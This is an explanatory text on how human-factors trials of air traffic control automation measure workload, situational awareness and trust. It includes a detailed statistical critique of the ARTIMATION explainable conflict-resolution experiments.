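A hierarchical task analysis can list the affected tasks by breaking a job down into goals, sub-goals and single actions. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European aviation project, bases a simplified method for non-specialists on this analysis. For example, an analyst can list the steps of solving a conflict by hand and with a tool at level 2 of the current Master Plan. Comparing the two lists shows where the controller might lose information because they no longer speak the clearance, or gain work because they have to check the tool's proposal.

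In the SESAR process, an "argument" is a claim that someone has to prove. The arguments form a tree with four main branches: people's roles, people and the system, teamwork and communication, and the transition to the new way of working, which includes acceptance, training and staffing. The roles branch starts with the claim that the human's role is consistent with human capabilities and limitations. The next claim down is that roles and responsibilities are clear and exhaustive, and the one below it is that their description covers every task a human will perform. The guidance lists the evidence that would prove each low-level claim and suggests ways to collect it.

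The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) is a complete assessment of this kind. It covers conflict detection and resolution tools that predict trajectories more accurately, partly because aircraft transmit their planned paths to the ground. The specialists judged eight of twelve arguments relevant and listed 23 possible problems and benefits under them. One possible benefit was lower workload, which they planned to assess with questionnaires and data recordings in real-time simulations. One possible problem was that controllers might be too slow to return to manual work if the automation failed, so the specialists planned to record and observe the handover. Teams in Bulgaria, Germany, Poland and Switzerland ran the simulations in 2022.

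In the final report, the specialists closed 13 of the 23 items and left 10 open, including all six about the division of work between controller and machine. None of the scenarios had directly tested the handover to manual work. Specialists may close an item when they see no need for further work on it, so "closed" means less than it sounds. They had listed lower workload under both the controller's tasks and the division of work with the machine. They closed the first entry and left the second open, although the evidence for both came from the same two simulations.

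According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2014) on the development of the process, the four steps stay the same as a system matures, but the claims and evidence become more detailed. In phase V1, a team defines the scope of an idea. In V2 it tests whether the idea is feasible, and in V3 it develops the system until industry can take over. New procedures, for example, only have to be free of contradictions at V1, but later they have to be clear and consistent. If a team at V2 tries a tool alongside live traffic, the trial is passive, meaning that the tool runs but controllers do not act on its output.

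Many project teams at first did much less than this. They thought that specifying workload as a trial measure was enough to cover human performance, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) on the project that promoted and monitored the process. That project's staff estimated that the share of projects with a suitable assessment rose from about 10 per cent to closer to 80 per cent over the programme. When Biede and Pelchen-Medwed reviewed the documents, however, they found that only 13 of the 21 research areas that needed an assessment had applied the process. In nine projects at V3, teams had closed an average of only 30 per cent of the issues they had identified, although the researchers had expected most to be closed by then.

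Trials need to measure situational awareness as well as workload, because a controller who has stopped following the traffic may also find the work easy. Lower workload is an improvement only if situational awareness does not fall with it.

### Asking controllers about their workload

SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide to choosing measures, recommends checking whether a workload measure changes when workload changes (sensitivity) and only then (selectivity). It also recommends checking whether the measure can identify the source of a change and whether taking it disturbs the work. No single instrument does well on all four criteria.

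The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that the controller completes after a run. The controller rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100, where a high performance score means poor performance. From each of the 15 possible pairs of these factors, the controller then chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it is chosen.

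Suppose a controller gives these answers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 840, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 56. Some researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which would be 42 here. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same method. The separate ratings help designers see whether a tool reduces time pressure but increases frustration, or the reverse. The main weakness is that the controller has to sum up a whole run from memory, so five frantic and dangerous minutes in an otherwise quiet 40-minute run may hardly affect the score.

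Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) tracks how workload changes during a run. At regular intervals, often every two to five minutes, a light or sound prompts the controller to press one of five buttons, from 1 for under-used to 5 for overloaded. Researchers can plot the answers against the number of aircraft or the moment when a conflict appeared. But each prompt interrupts the controller slightly, and controllers are most likely to miss one when they are busiest. If researchers leave out the missed prompts, the average will be too low. The five-point scale is also coarse, and many runs produce little except twos and threes.

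Controllers choose a rating on the Bedford scale by answering up to three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the task could be completed, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without a reduction. A "no" to the first question gives a rating of 10, a "no" to the second gives 7 to 9, and a "no" to the third gives 4 to 6. If all three answers are "yes", the rating is 1 to 3. Within each band, the controller chooses the description that best matches how much spare mental capacity was left. NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* sets limits for spacecraft of at most 3 for normal tasks and at most 6 for abnormal ones. It recommends the Bedford scale for checking a finished design and the NASA-TLX for improving one, because a single Bedford rating does not show what caused the workload. Averages of Bedford ratings are also hard to interpret, because the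 step from 3 to 4 means that the workload is no longer satisfactory, while the step from 1 to 2 means very little.

A lower score on these instruments is not always better. NASA warns that people with too little to do become bored, pay less attention and make more errors, and that automation can cause this by leaving them with nothing to do but monitor. A controller who presses button 1 throughout a run with a level 3 tool may be comfortable, or may no longer be following the traffic.

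### Signals from the brain, eyes and heart

Physiological measures don't interrupt controllers or rely on their memory. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Increased mental effort usually strengthens slow "theta" waves at the front of the head and weakens the somewhat faster "alpha" waves towards the back. The ratio of theta to alpha should therefore rise with workload. If theta rises from 6.0 to 6.6 units and alpha falls from 4.0 to 3.3, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.0.

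Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, measured this ratio with an eight-electrode headset to compare two of the ARTIMATION displays. Each participant first sat with closed eyes for a minute so that the researchers could find the frequency at which that person's alpha waves were strongest. If the peak was at 10 cycles per second, for example, they counted 4 to 8 cycles per second as theta and 8 to 12 as alpha. They corrected for blinks and marked any one-second segment with an implausibly strong signal as faulty.

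The ratio was lower with the heat map than with the plain solution, which may mean that the task was easier or that participants were less engaged, since alpha waves also become stronger when people relax or grow drowsy. Alpha waves also vary with what people are looking at, which complicates comparisons between sparse and detailed displays. Muscle activity from talking can contaminate the signal too, and controllers talk for much of their working day.

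Eye trackers record where controllers look, for how long, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also react to light, so a bright heat map and a dark radar screen would produce different pupil sizes even if they demanded the same effort. Gaze direction shows whether a controller looked at an aircraft before accepting an advisory about it, but not whether the controller took in the level on the aircraft's label.

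The usual heart measure is the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall under mental effort or stress. Speaking changes breathing, which changes heart rhythm, so a tool that replaces radio calls with data messages could alter the measure without changing the mental work. SafeTeam's 2025 guide says more generally that a sign of arousal may reflect stress, engagement or surprise, and advises using physiological measures only together with other kinds of evidence.

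### Probing awareness and rating it

Researchers assess situational awareness either by questioning controllers about the traffic or by having them rate their own awareness. These are the four main instruments:

| Instrument | What the controller does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Answers questions from memory after researchers stop the simulation without warning and blank the screens | Share of answers that match the simulator's record |
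| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | Accepts a question when ready, then answers it while the traffic keeps moving and the screens stay on | Time taken to answer correctly |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | Rates ten aspects of the run afterwards, each from 1 to 7 | Understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention) |
| SASHA questionnaire (Situational Awareness for SHAPE) | Rates afterwards how often they felt ahead of the traffic, how often a call surprised them, and so on | Average rating, with unfavourable items reversed |

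During a SAGAT freeze, researchers might ask a controller about IVB995's climb through the level of DJK0905. "At what level is DJK0905?" tests perception, "Which aircraft's level will IVB995 climb through?" tests understanding, and "Which of the two will be higher in three minutes?" tests anticipation. Researchers check the answers against the simulator's record, so the controller's confidence does not affect the score. But stopping the traffic interrupts the work, and controllers who expect a freeze may start to memorise details they would normally look up. Researchers also cannot use the method with live traffic.

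Good controllers do not keep everything in their heads, and SPAM allows for this. A controller who knows where to find DJK0905's level can answer within a second or two, while one who has lost track must search for it. The delay before the controller accepts the question also roughly indicates workload. However, the questions add work and can draw attention to possible problems. A controller asked whether two aircraft will conflict will probably look at them more closely than before.

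Self-ratings take little effort and hardly disturb the run, which helps explain their popularity, but SART can count a lighter workload as better situational awareness, which is a problem when evaluating automation. Suppose a controller's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand on attention and 18 for supply of attention. The score is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If a tool reduces demand to 8 and the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 25.

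The SASHA questionnaire, which EUROCONTROL developed in its SHAPE programme on human–automation partnerships, is closer to a controller's experience, but its ratings depend on what the controller noticed. A controller who overlooked a conflict that was resolved because another aircraft happened to turn will remember no surprise and give a good rating.

Self-rated and probed awareness can differ mainly because people cannot report what they do not know they missed. Ratings given after a run also depend on how the run ended and how easy the work felt. A display that looks clear and certain may make controllers feel well informed and check the aircraft less often, so their ratings could rise while their probe scores fall. Conversely, a controller may fail a freeze question about an aircraft's exact speed but be right to feel in control, because the speed did not matter. Well-chosen probes therefore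 cover facts the controller needs for the next few decisions.

In their plan for assessing the improved conflict tools, the specialists recommended measuring situational awareness with both questionnaires and probes, which are harder to use. The methods listed for the four simulations include questionnaires, debriefings, observations and recorded data, but no probes. The specialists still closed the item about better awareness, on the grounds that it had improved in the Bulgarian simulation and remained acceptable in the Swiss one. This is reasonable evidence that the controllers felt well informed, but much weaker evidence that they were.

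### Trust in words and trust in action

Trust questionnaires follow the same pattern as SASHA. In EUROCONTROL's SATI, controllers rate how reliable, accurate and understandable they found the system, and how confident they felt working with it. Cartocci and colleagues wrote their own questions, which participants answered on a five-point scale after using each display. Questions written for one trial can fit the tool well, but nobody can compare the scores with those from other trials. Cartocci and colleagues also calculated an EEG index of acceptance from the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the forehead. The index is supposed to show whether a person feels drawn to something or inclined to withdraw from it, but that doesn't establish whether they would act on a tool's advice.

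Reliance is what controllers actually do with the advice. Software can log whether they accept an advisory, how long they take and whether they check anything first. The simplest measure, the share of advisories accepted, can mislead because it doesn't distinguish sound advisories from faulty ones. If a tool gives 20 advisories, 16 sound and 4 faulty, a controller who accepts 14 sound ones and no faulty ones has the same acceptance rate as one who accepts 11 sound ones and 3 faulty ones, even though only the first can tell good advice from bad.

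Trust should match how reliable the tool is, so a high trust score is not a success in itself. Researchers can only test this match if some of the advice is wrong. If errors are frequent, controllers soon learn to distrust the tool, and the trial no longer resembles work with a reliable product. If errors are rare, the trial yields few observations. For example, if each of 21 controllers receives one faulty advisory and all of them reject it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 13 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit).

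What controllers say about trust and what they do can also differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. Controllers may say they trust a system because they like the people who built it, or accept advice they distrust because they have no time to find an alternative. In the assessment of the improved conflict tools, controllers on average gave medium to high ratings for trust and reliability. Observers in the Bulgarian simulation saw them scanning for conflicts themselves and considering other solutions, as they would at work. These findings are consistent, since a sensible controller can rate a tool highly and still check it.

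### Who is compared with whom, and with what

Controllers differ widely in skill and in how they use rating scales. One may rate the workload of a busy hour at 30 on the NASA-TLX, while another rates it at 60. Most trials therefore use a within-participant design, in which each controller works with every version of the tool and researchers compare that controller's results across versions. If the first controller's rating falls from 30 to 25 and the second's from 60 to 55, researchers can see a 5-point improvement for each, despite the 30-point gap between them.

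The weakness of this design is that each run affects the next. Controllers learn, get tired and may recognise the traffic. If everyone used the plain display first and the heat map second, practice alone could make the heat map look better. Researchers often deal with this by using a Latin square, a table in which each display appears once in every row and once in every column. With the three ARTIMATION displays, it could look like this:

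| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
| Group 2 | Heat map | Storyboard | Plain solution |
| Group 3 | Storyboard | Plain solution | Heat map |

Each display now comes first, second and third equally often, so practice and tiredness affect all three alike. However, the square does not balance which display follows which. The heat map comes straight after the plain solution in two of the three groups, but the plain solution never comes straight after the heat map. If the heat map teaches controllers something that they then use with the storyboard, part of the storyboard's measured benefit comes from the heat map. Using all six possible orders would solve this, but a small trial would then have only a handful of people per order.

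Cartocci and colleagues used a Latin square to set the order of the displays. They gave participants a warm-up scenario with each display and analysed only the scenario that followed. The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at the French aviation school ENAC, and 10 students near the end of their training. They kept each session under an hour and a half so that tiredness would not distort the results. This was sensible, but such a short trial could not show how people use such displays after months of work.

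A trial's baseline determines what it can show. Cartocci and colleagues compared the heat map with a plain display that already proposed a solution, whereas the system controllers currently use only shows which aircraft are in conflict. Their comparison can show what the heat map adds to a proposed solution, but not whether either display is better than the current system. If a trial instead compares a new tool with the current system and the new tool does better, the improvement may come from the proposed solution, the explanation or a better screen, and the trial cannot separate these effects. A study with three conditions (the current system, the proposed solution alone, and the proposed solution with its explanation) could measure both the effect of the explanation and any improvement over the current system, but it would need more runs.

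Runs with and without a new tool also need the same traffic to be comparable. The Bulgarian team used recorded traffic from the busiest day of 2019, increased by 10 per cent, for both. The Swiss team based its reference runs on 2019 traffic but ran the new tool with both 2019 traffic and the demand forecast for 2035. Comparing the reference runs with the 2035 runs would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the extra aircraft.

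Even with the same traffic, comparisons can favour the old system because controllers have more experience with it. The Swiss simulation had 2 training runs and 11 measured ones, while its controllers may have used their normal tools for years. A new tool may therefore do badly at first and prove useful later. In the Polish simulation, controllers reported lower situational awareness, and the specialists thought that an unfamiliar system and an unstable simulator could partly explain this. Trials can also make a new tool look better than it is, because people who know they are taking part in a study often try harder than usual.

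### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Many trials of controller tools have about 20 participants or fewer, which limits the effects they can detect. For example, in a study where 21 people each work under two conditions, researchers can test whether the average difference between each person's two scores is further from zero than chance would easily explain. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, this study has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) only if the effect is about 0.64 standard deviations or larger. The standard deviation here measures how much the differences vary from person to person.

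If the differences in NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the study can detect an average change of 0.64 × 15 = 9.6 points with 80 per cent power. If an explanation raises workload by only 5 points, the study has about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. With nine controllers, the number in the Bulgarian simulation, the threshold for 80 per cent power rises to just over one standard deviation, or 16 points. Frequent ISA prompts do not solve this, because collecting 200 ratings does not increase the number of controllers sampled.

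The confidence interval is more informative than the word "significant". If workload in the study of 21 people rises by an average of 2 points, the standard error is 15/√21 = 3.3 points and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −5 to +9. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it is compatible with anything from a small fall in workload to a rise of 9 points, which a controller in a busy sector might well notice.

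Small trials can also appear to show effects that don't exist. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated questionnaire items at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect even if the tool changes nothing. Naming the most important measure before the trial begins helps reduce this risk.

To show that a tool leaves workload or awareness practically unchanged, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing any data, they decide on the largest difference that would not matter, for example 5 points on the NASA-TLX. They then test whether the true difference is above −5 and whether it is below +5, by checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between those limits. Because researchers must show that any difference is small, a small or noisy study fails to show equivalence, whereas in an ordinary test it would tend to produce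 a reassuring "no significant difference".

With 21 participants and a standard deviation of 15, the 90 per cent interval extends 5.6 points to each side of the average. Even if the measured difference were exactly zero, the interval would go beyond the 5-point limits, so this study could not show that the difference lies within them. If the tool truly makes no difference, a study would need nearly 80 participants for an 80 per cent chance of showing this. With 21 participants, it would have that chance only if the margin were about 10 points. If only an increase in workload would be a concern, researchers can test that one limit, and about 57 participants would be enough for the 5-point margin.

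A margin also needs a justification. For workload, researchers might look for the rise in NASA-TLX score at which controllers start to miss readback errors or late conflicts. For awareness, they might ask experienced controllers how many more wrong answers to a probe they would tolerate. Neither method works for accidents, which are too rare to count in a simulator. Researchers have little common practice to draw on. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the European project EHRA responds to a lack of standardised measures of human performance and safety, and aims to give regulators a validated method for assessing how people and automation work together.

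## Do explanations of a proposed solution lower workload?

An explanation can make an advisory quicker to check, but the controller also has to spend time reading it. Researchers in the ARTIMATION project tested this trade-off in Toulouse in 2022. They showed 21 people proposed solutions to conflicts, with and without a visual explanation, and later published two main analyses. In the 2024 analysis, most participants preferred the solution without an explanation. In the later analysis, recordings of brain activity suggested that workload was lower when the explanation was a heat map. These findings are compatible, but the two analyses also contradict each other on one question about the same participants.

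### A video, a solution and a drawing

The participants sat at an en-route working position in the simulator of the French aviation school ENAC. The 11 experts had worked as controllers for 15 years on average, and the other 10 participants were students. In their 2024 paper, Hurter and colleagues describe four steps for each conflict:

1. The participant watched a 45-second video of the traffic, which showed the aircraft in conflict and the others around them.
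2. The screen showed a solution for 60 seconds, either plain, with a heat map or as a storyboard. The participant could move on after 30 seconds.
3. The participant drew the solution they would give.
4. The participant answered a questionnaire.

The researchers placed recorded traffic from 2016 in a fictitious training sector and altered it so that aircraft would conflict. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and asked three controllers to confirm the difficulty.

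Participants in this experiment studied a solution without controlling traffic, speaking to pilots or looking after other flights. Cartocci and colleagues call the simulator high-fidelity, while *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment a low-fidelity simulation. Both descriptions are fair, because the room resembled a control centre but the task left out most of a controller's work. The project team claimed "operational feasibility and partial trust" in its official report, CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*. The claim of feasibility is generous, because no one had used the tool to control aircraft.

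The experiment's 30-second minimum viewing time favoured the richer displays. In a working sector, a controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two, so spending 30 seconds on one advisory would replace at least 15 of those looks. In the experiment, participants had to wait 30 seconds even if they understood the plain solution after five, so reading a richer display for that long took no extra time. The minimum therefore hid the plain solution's speed, which controllers later saw as its main advantage.

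### Most participants preferred the plain solution

After working with each display, participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two were about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues combined the ratings into an acceptability score. The plain solution scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). This preference came mainly from the experts, while the students' scores did not differ significantly between displays.

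In the debriefings, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the plain solution. The experts chose it mostly because it let them decide faster, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Of the other students, three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues write that students generally favoured the heat map, which does not fit their own count. They may mean that students praised it more than the experts did, for its colours and for leaving them free to find their own solution.

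Participants also found the plain solution easier to understand than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and more usable (p = 0.049). Their trust did not differ significantly between displays. Hurter and colleagues mention no correction for their many comparisons, so the p-values just below 0.05 are weak evidence. The storyboard's much lower acceptability and the lopsided vote in the debriefings are stronger evidence.

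The averages in the 2024 paper need a separate warning. These are some of them:

| Statement | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situational awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed this (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
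| I understand why the tool proposed this (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The paper reports on 21 people, but these averages appear to come from only nine. An average of 3.22 is possible with nine whole-number answers (29 divided by 9) but not with 21, where the nearest possible averages are 3.19 and 3.24. Of the 45 averages for single displays in the 2024 tables, 43 are multiples of one-ninth, rounded to two decimals. They also match the results for the first nine experts published in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022). One exception is the heat map's 2.33 for future use, which became 2.23 in 2024, probably because of a misprint. The significance tests seem to cover the whole group, since they compare experts with students.

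The nine experts' ratings of situational awareness add up to 27 points for the plain solution, 28 for the heat map and 29 for the storyboard. Such small differences mean very little with nine people, because one expert answering 5 instead of 3 could account for the whole difference between the plain solution and the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2022 that more explanation increased situational awareness and trust.

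The last two rows of the table are more informative, because an explanation should above all help people understand why the tool proposed something. For hard conflicts, the experts gave all three displays the same average. In the full group, the plain solution was even rated highest for understanding how the tool reached its advice. Experts gave it 4.0 on average, against 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, and students gave 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7, respectively.

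The display without reasons did best on this question, which seems odd. Perhaps a simple picture makes people feel they understand it, while a more detailed one makes them notice how much they do not. The experiment does not show whether that feeling was justified, because the researchers asked participants whether they understood but did not test them, for example by moving one aircraft and asking what the tool would now propose.

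### Lower workload in the brain recordings

The project's researchers continued to analyse the results after it ended two years in, according to CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION research*. Cartocci and colleagues measured workload by the ratio of theta to alpha brain waves, which was significantly lower with the heat map than with the plain solution (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034). Experts and students showed almost the same change.

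They give the size of this effect as 0.016, which would normally count as very small. They label the number "partial eta squared", but their own table shows that it is something else. The table divides the variation in the ratio into parts, measured as sums of squares:

- 0.313 for the difference between the displays
- 1.139 for other variation within each participant
- 18.196 for differences between participants, including those between experts and students

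The display accounts for 0.016 of all variation (0.313 divided by the total). Partial eta squared leaves out the differences between participants, so it is 0.313 / (0.313 + 1.139) = 0.22. This figure is more useful here because each participant saw both displays and the question is how much their own workload changed.

Calculated from the same numbers, the average fall in the ratio was about 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.33, so the true average effect could be close to zero. Even if it is as large as the estimate, an exact repeat of the study would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding a significant result. The change also varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the ratio would have risen with the heat map for six or seven of the 21 participants.

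Cartocci and colleagues tested four outcomes: workload, willingness to use the tool, its expected effect on work performance, and an EEG index of acceptance. If the heat map affected none of these, and the four results were independent, there would still be a 19 per cent chance of at least one result with p < 0.05. A simple correction for four tests would require p < 0.0125, and none of the results meets that threshold. However, lower workload is the paper's first hypothesis, so one could treat that test as the main one. This argument would be stronger if the researchers had registered the hypothesis before the experiment, but they mention no registration.

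The two papers also describe the session differently. In the 2024 paper, participants saw three conflicts with each display, and the researchers analysed the last two. In the EEG paper, participants saw two with each display, and the researchers analysed one. The participants appear to be the same people, so the EEG analysis seems to leave out one conflict per display as well as the whole storyboard condition. Cartocci and colleagues do not explain why. With one reading per display, a participant who got an easier conflict with the heat map would show a lower ratio for that reason alone. The researchers varied the pairing of conflicts and displays to balance this out, but with 21 people some imbalance could easily remain.

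Leaving out the storyboard also creates a problem with the order of the displays. A Latin square for three displays cannot balance the order of any two of them. In the square shown in the previous section, two of the three groups see the plain solution before the heat map, and every other three-by-three square has the same two-to-one imbalance in one direction or the other. If about 14 of the 21 participants saw the plain solution first, they were more practised and relaxed by the time they reached the heat map, which could explain part of the fall in workload. If the imbalance went the other way, the heat map's true benefit would be larger than the measured one. Cartocci and colleagues do not break down their results by order.

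The heat map's extra visual detail probably did not cause the fall in the ratio. Detailed, colourful pictures usually weaken the alpha waves at the back of the head, which would have raised the ratio.

The lower ratio could reflect easier checking or less engagement. Performance data would help to separate these explanations, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measures of speed, accuracy or errors. The solutions that participants drew might have provided some of this data. If participants had drawn equally safe solutions with a lower ratio, the case for a real saving in effort would be much stronger. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that tools like the heat map could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but their experiment gives no evidence of either.

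### Opposite answers to the same two questions

The lower workload is consistent with the preference for the plain solution. A heat map may make a single conflict easier to think through when the controller has nothing else to do, but still be too slow or too cluttered for a busy sector. The experts judged the displays as tools for their job, while the EEG recorded their effort in a much simpler task.

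The results on willingness to use the tool are harder to reconcile. Cartocci and colleagues measured it with the same two statements that Hurter and colleagues had combined into acceptability. They also found a significant difference between the displays (F(1,19) = 4.45, p = 0.048), but they write that willingness was greater with the heat map. In the 2024 paper, responses to the same two statements favoured the plain solution.

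An F test can show that two averages differ, but not which is higher, and the tables in the EEG paper do not list the averages. Most of the other evidence favours the plain solution. The first nine experts rated it higher on both statements, and 17 of the 21 participants chose it in the debriefings. The heat map could have the higher overall average only if the students preferred it strongly enough to outweigh the experts. The two groups would then have opposite preferences, but the test for such a difference between them was not significant (p = 0.43), and the students had shown no significant preference in 2024.

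The text of the EEG paper may report the direction backwards, or its authors may have selected or coded the answers differently. Cartocci and colleagues state that the data are in the project's repository on Zenodo, a research data-sharing website, so someone could recalculate the averages. ARTIMATION (2022) deposited the full validation report there too, but it is open only to people who request access. For now, the claim that explanations made participants more willing to use the tool is too uncertain to rely on.

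Participants also rated whether each display would make them faster, more accurate and better at their work, and whether it would make the work easier. Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference between the plain solution and the heat map on the combined usefulness score (p = 0.62). Students expected much more benefit from both displays than experts did.

In the 2024 analysis, students scored highest on the EEG index of acceptance with the heat map, and experts with the storyboard, which no expert had preferred. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index measures instinctive attraction, whereas the questionnaires measure a considered judgement about using the tool at work. That is possible, but none of the differences between displays was statistically significant, so they may be noise. Even if the experts were drawn to the storyboard, their considered judgement would be the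 better guide to whether they would want it on a radar screen.

### Clutter, fixation and doubt

The controllers' main objection to the heat map was that its coloured areas covered other information on the radar picture. Some experts found it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. The controllers also disliked the red, which normally means that they must act immediately. On the heat map, red marked places where an aircraft would come within 7 nautical miles of another, including on paths that nobody had proposed. Where red and green overlapped, an aircraft could pass through only if the other aircraft turned far enough. Controllers therefore had to interpret the colours before they could use them. One of the first nine experts thought that controllers have about one second to understand what a tool proposes.

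The concern about the storyboard was fixation, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. A controller who follows a sequence of pictures about one conflict may stop noticing the rest of the sector. Some experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen, which would also take the controller's eyes off the traffic. Most controllers said they would need more time to study and check solutions with these displays, which could raise their workload and make them miss other events.

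Some of the participants' concerns were about the advice itself, regardless of how the tool displayed it. Participants said that a solution different from their own made them think twice, and students began to doubt their own plans. Experts tended to assume that their own solution was best, and some pointed out that the algorithm did not account for one of their strategies. They might turn several aircraft slightly to share the burden between flights, while the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. A heat map can show which turns are safe, but it does not resolve a disagreement about which solution is fairer.

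The experts predicted these failures but did not observe them. The experiment included no other traffic for participants to miss, so it could not show whether either display causes tunnelling. Participants also had little training with the new displays, and the plain solution resembled tools they already knew, so more practice might have made the heat map quicker to read. Still, the experts had long experience of dividing their attention between aircraft, which the EEG experiment did not require.

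Students said the heat map let them see several usable paths, so they could choose one that avoided bad weather the algorithm did not know about. One participant found the coloured area easier to remember than a turn given in degrees. A plain solution gives a controller less information when the proposed path leads into turbulence.

### When is an explanation worth the effort?

An explanation saves a controller effort overall only if understanding it takes less effort than it saves in checking the proposed solution. Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to check a solution for two aircraft without an explanation. If a heat map takes 8 seconds to read and reduces the remaining check to 5, the total rises to 13 seconds. For a conflict between five aircraft, checking the solution without an explanation might take 40 seconds. A heat map that takes 15 seconds to read and leaves 12 seconds of checking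 would save 13 seconds.

This trade-off could explain why the evidence is mixed. The EEG ratio fell in an experiment where participants had plenty of time to read. Controllers who imagined the same displays in a busy sector expected their workload to rise. Cocchioni and colleagues report that in MAHALO, another European project, the amount of information shown with an advisory had no overall effect. These results do not carry equal weight, since the rise is a prediction and the fall comes from one small study. They could still be consistent if the displays saved different amounts of checking and the users had different amounts of spare time.

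On this reasoning, explanations should be most valuable for complicated conflicts, because these take longest to check. Most participants, however, considered the heat map and the storyboard less suitable for complex situations. They thought the plain solution could help when three or more aircraft were involved, but saw little use for an advisory with only two. A complex conflict often comes at a busy time, when a controller may not have 15 uninterrupted seconds to read an explanation, even if reading it would save time later.

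The researchers drew different practical conclusions from the experiment. Hurter and colleagues recommend not giving explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They prefer pictures that help controllers form their own view of the problem, and would keep explanations for training, system development and the analysis of unexpected behaviour. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise recommend transparency mainly for work without time pressure, such as planning. In urgent situations, they think it would be enough to show how far apart the proposed solution will keep the aircraft. Cartocci and colleagues are more optimistic about the heat map. They argue that en-route controllers have more use for detailed explanations than tower controllers because they work with longer time horizons. But the experts in the experiment, most of whom had en-route experience, thought they had too little time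 for detailed explanations.

As a compromise, several participants suggested showing an explanation only on request. This would keep the screen clear, and a controller could ignore the heat map when the solution was obviously right. It would also help because a designer cannot know in advance which solutions will puzzle which controller. But the controller would have to notice that something needed explaining, and someone who accepts a faulty solution because it looks plausible has no reason to ask for an explanation. Some controllers feared that people who trust a tool would get into the habit of not checking what it proposes.

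The ARTIMATION team also built a prototype that chooses how much information to show. According to CORDIS, it uses brain signals and can switch between levels of transparency as the operator's workload, stress or acceptance changes. In principle, it could remove the heat map when the controller becomes busy. This would probably be difficult using the EEG ratio alone, because the average difference between the two displays was only about half as large as its variation from person to person. A system that relied on one reading would often be wrong, and removing the display at the wrong moment could itself distract the controller.

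Training allows more time to read explanations. Five of the first nine experts thought it would be interesting to use the tools in training, for example to compare ways of solving the same conflict. Two warned against introducing them too early, because trainees might copy the algorithm before developing their own strategies. According to its official report, the project shortened training, but the conflict experiment did not compare training times.

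ARTIMATION's successor, TRUSTY, examines the question in remote digital towers, where controllers manage an airport from elsewhere using cameras and screens. Hurter and colleagues say it places more emphasis on transparency and trustworthiness. Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers to need much shorter explanations than en-route controllers, perhaps only colour-coded alerts, because they often have to act immediately.

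## Do displays of the traffic problem itself help controllers?

The experts in the ARTIMATION experiment wanted to decide quickly and tended to prefer their own solutions to the algorithm's, so explaining the algorithm does little to help them. Some designers therefore leave the algorithm out and display the traffic problem itself, showing which headings, speeds, levels or waypoints would cause a conflict and which would not. In experiments, people have usually understood conflicts better with these displays than with a conventional screen. But their workload has hardly changed, and some have used the extra precision to let aircraft pass closer together.

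### Drawing the limits instead of an answer

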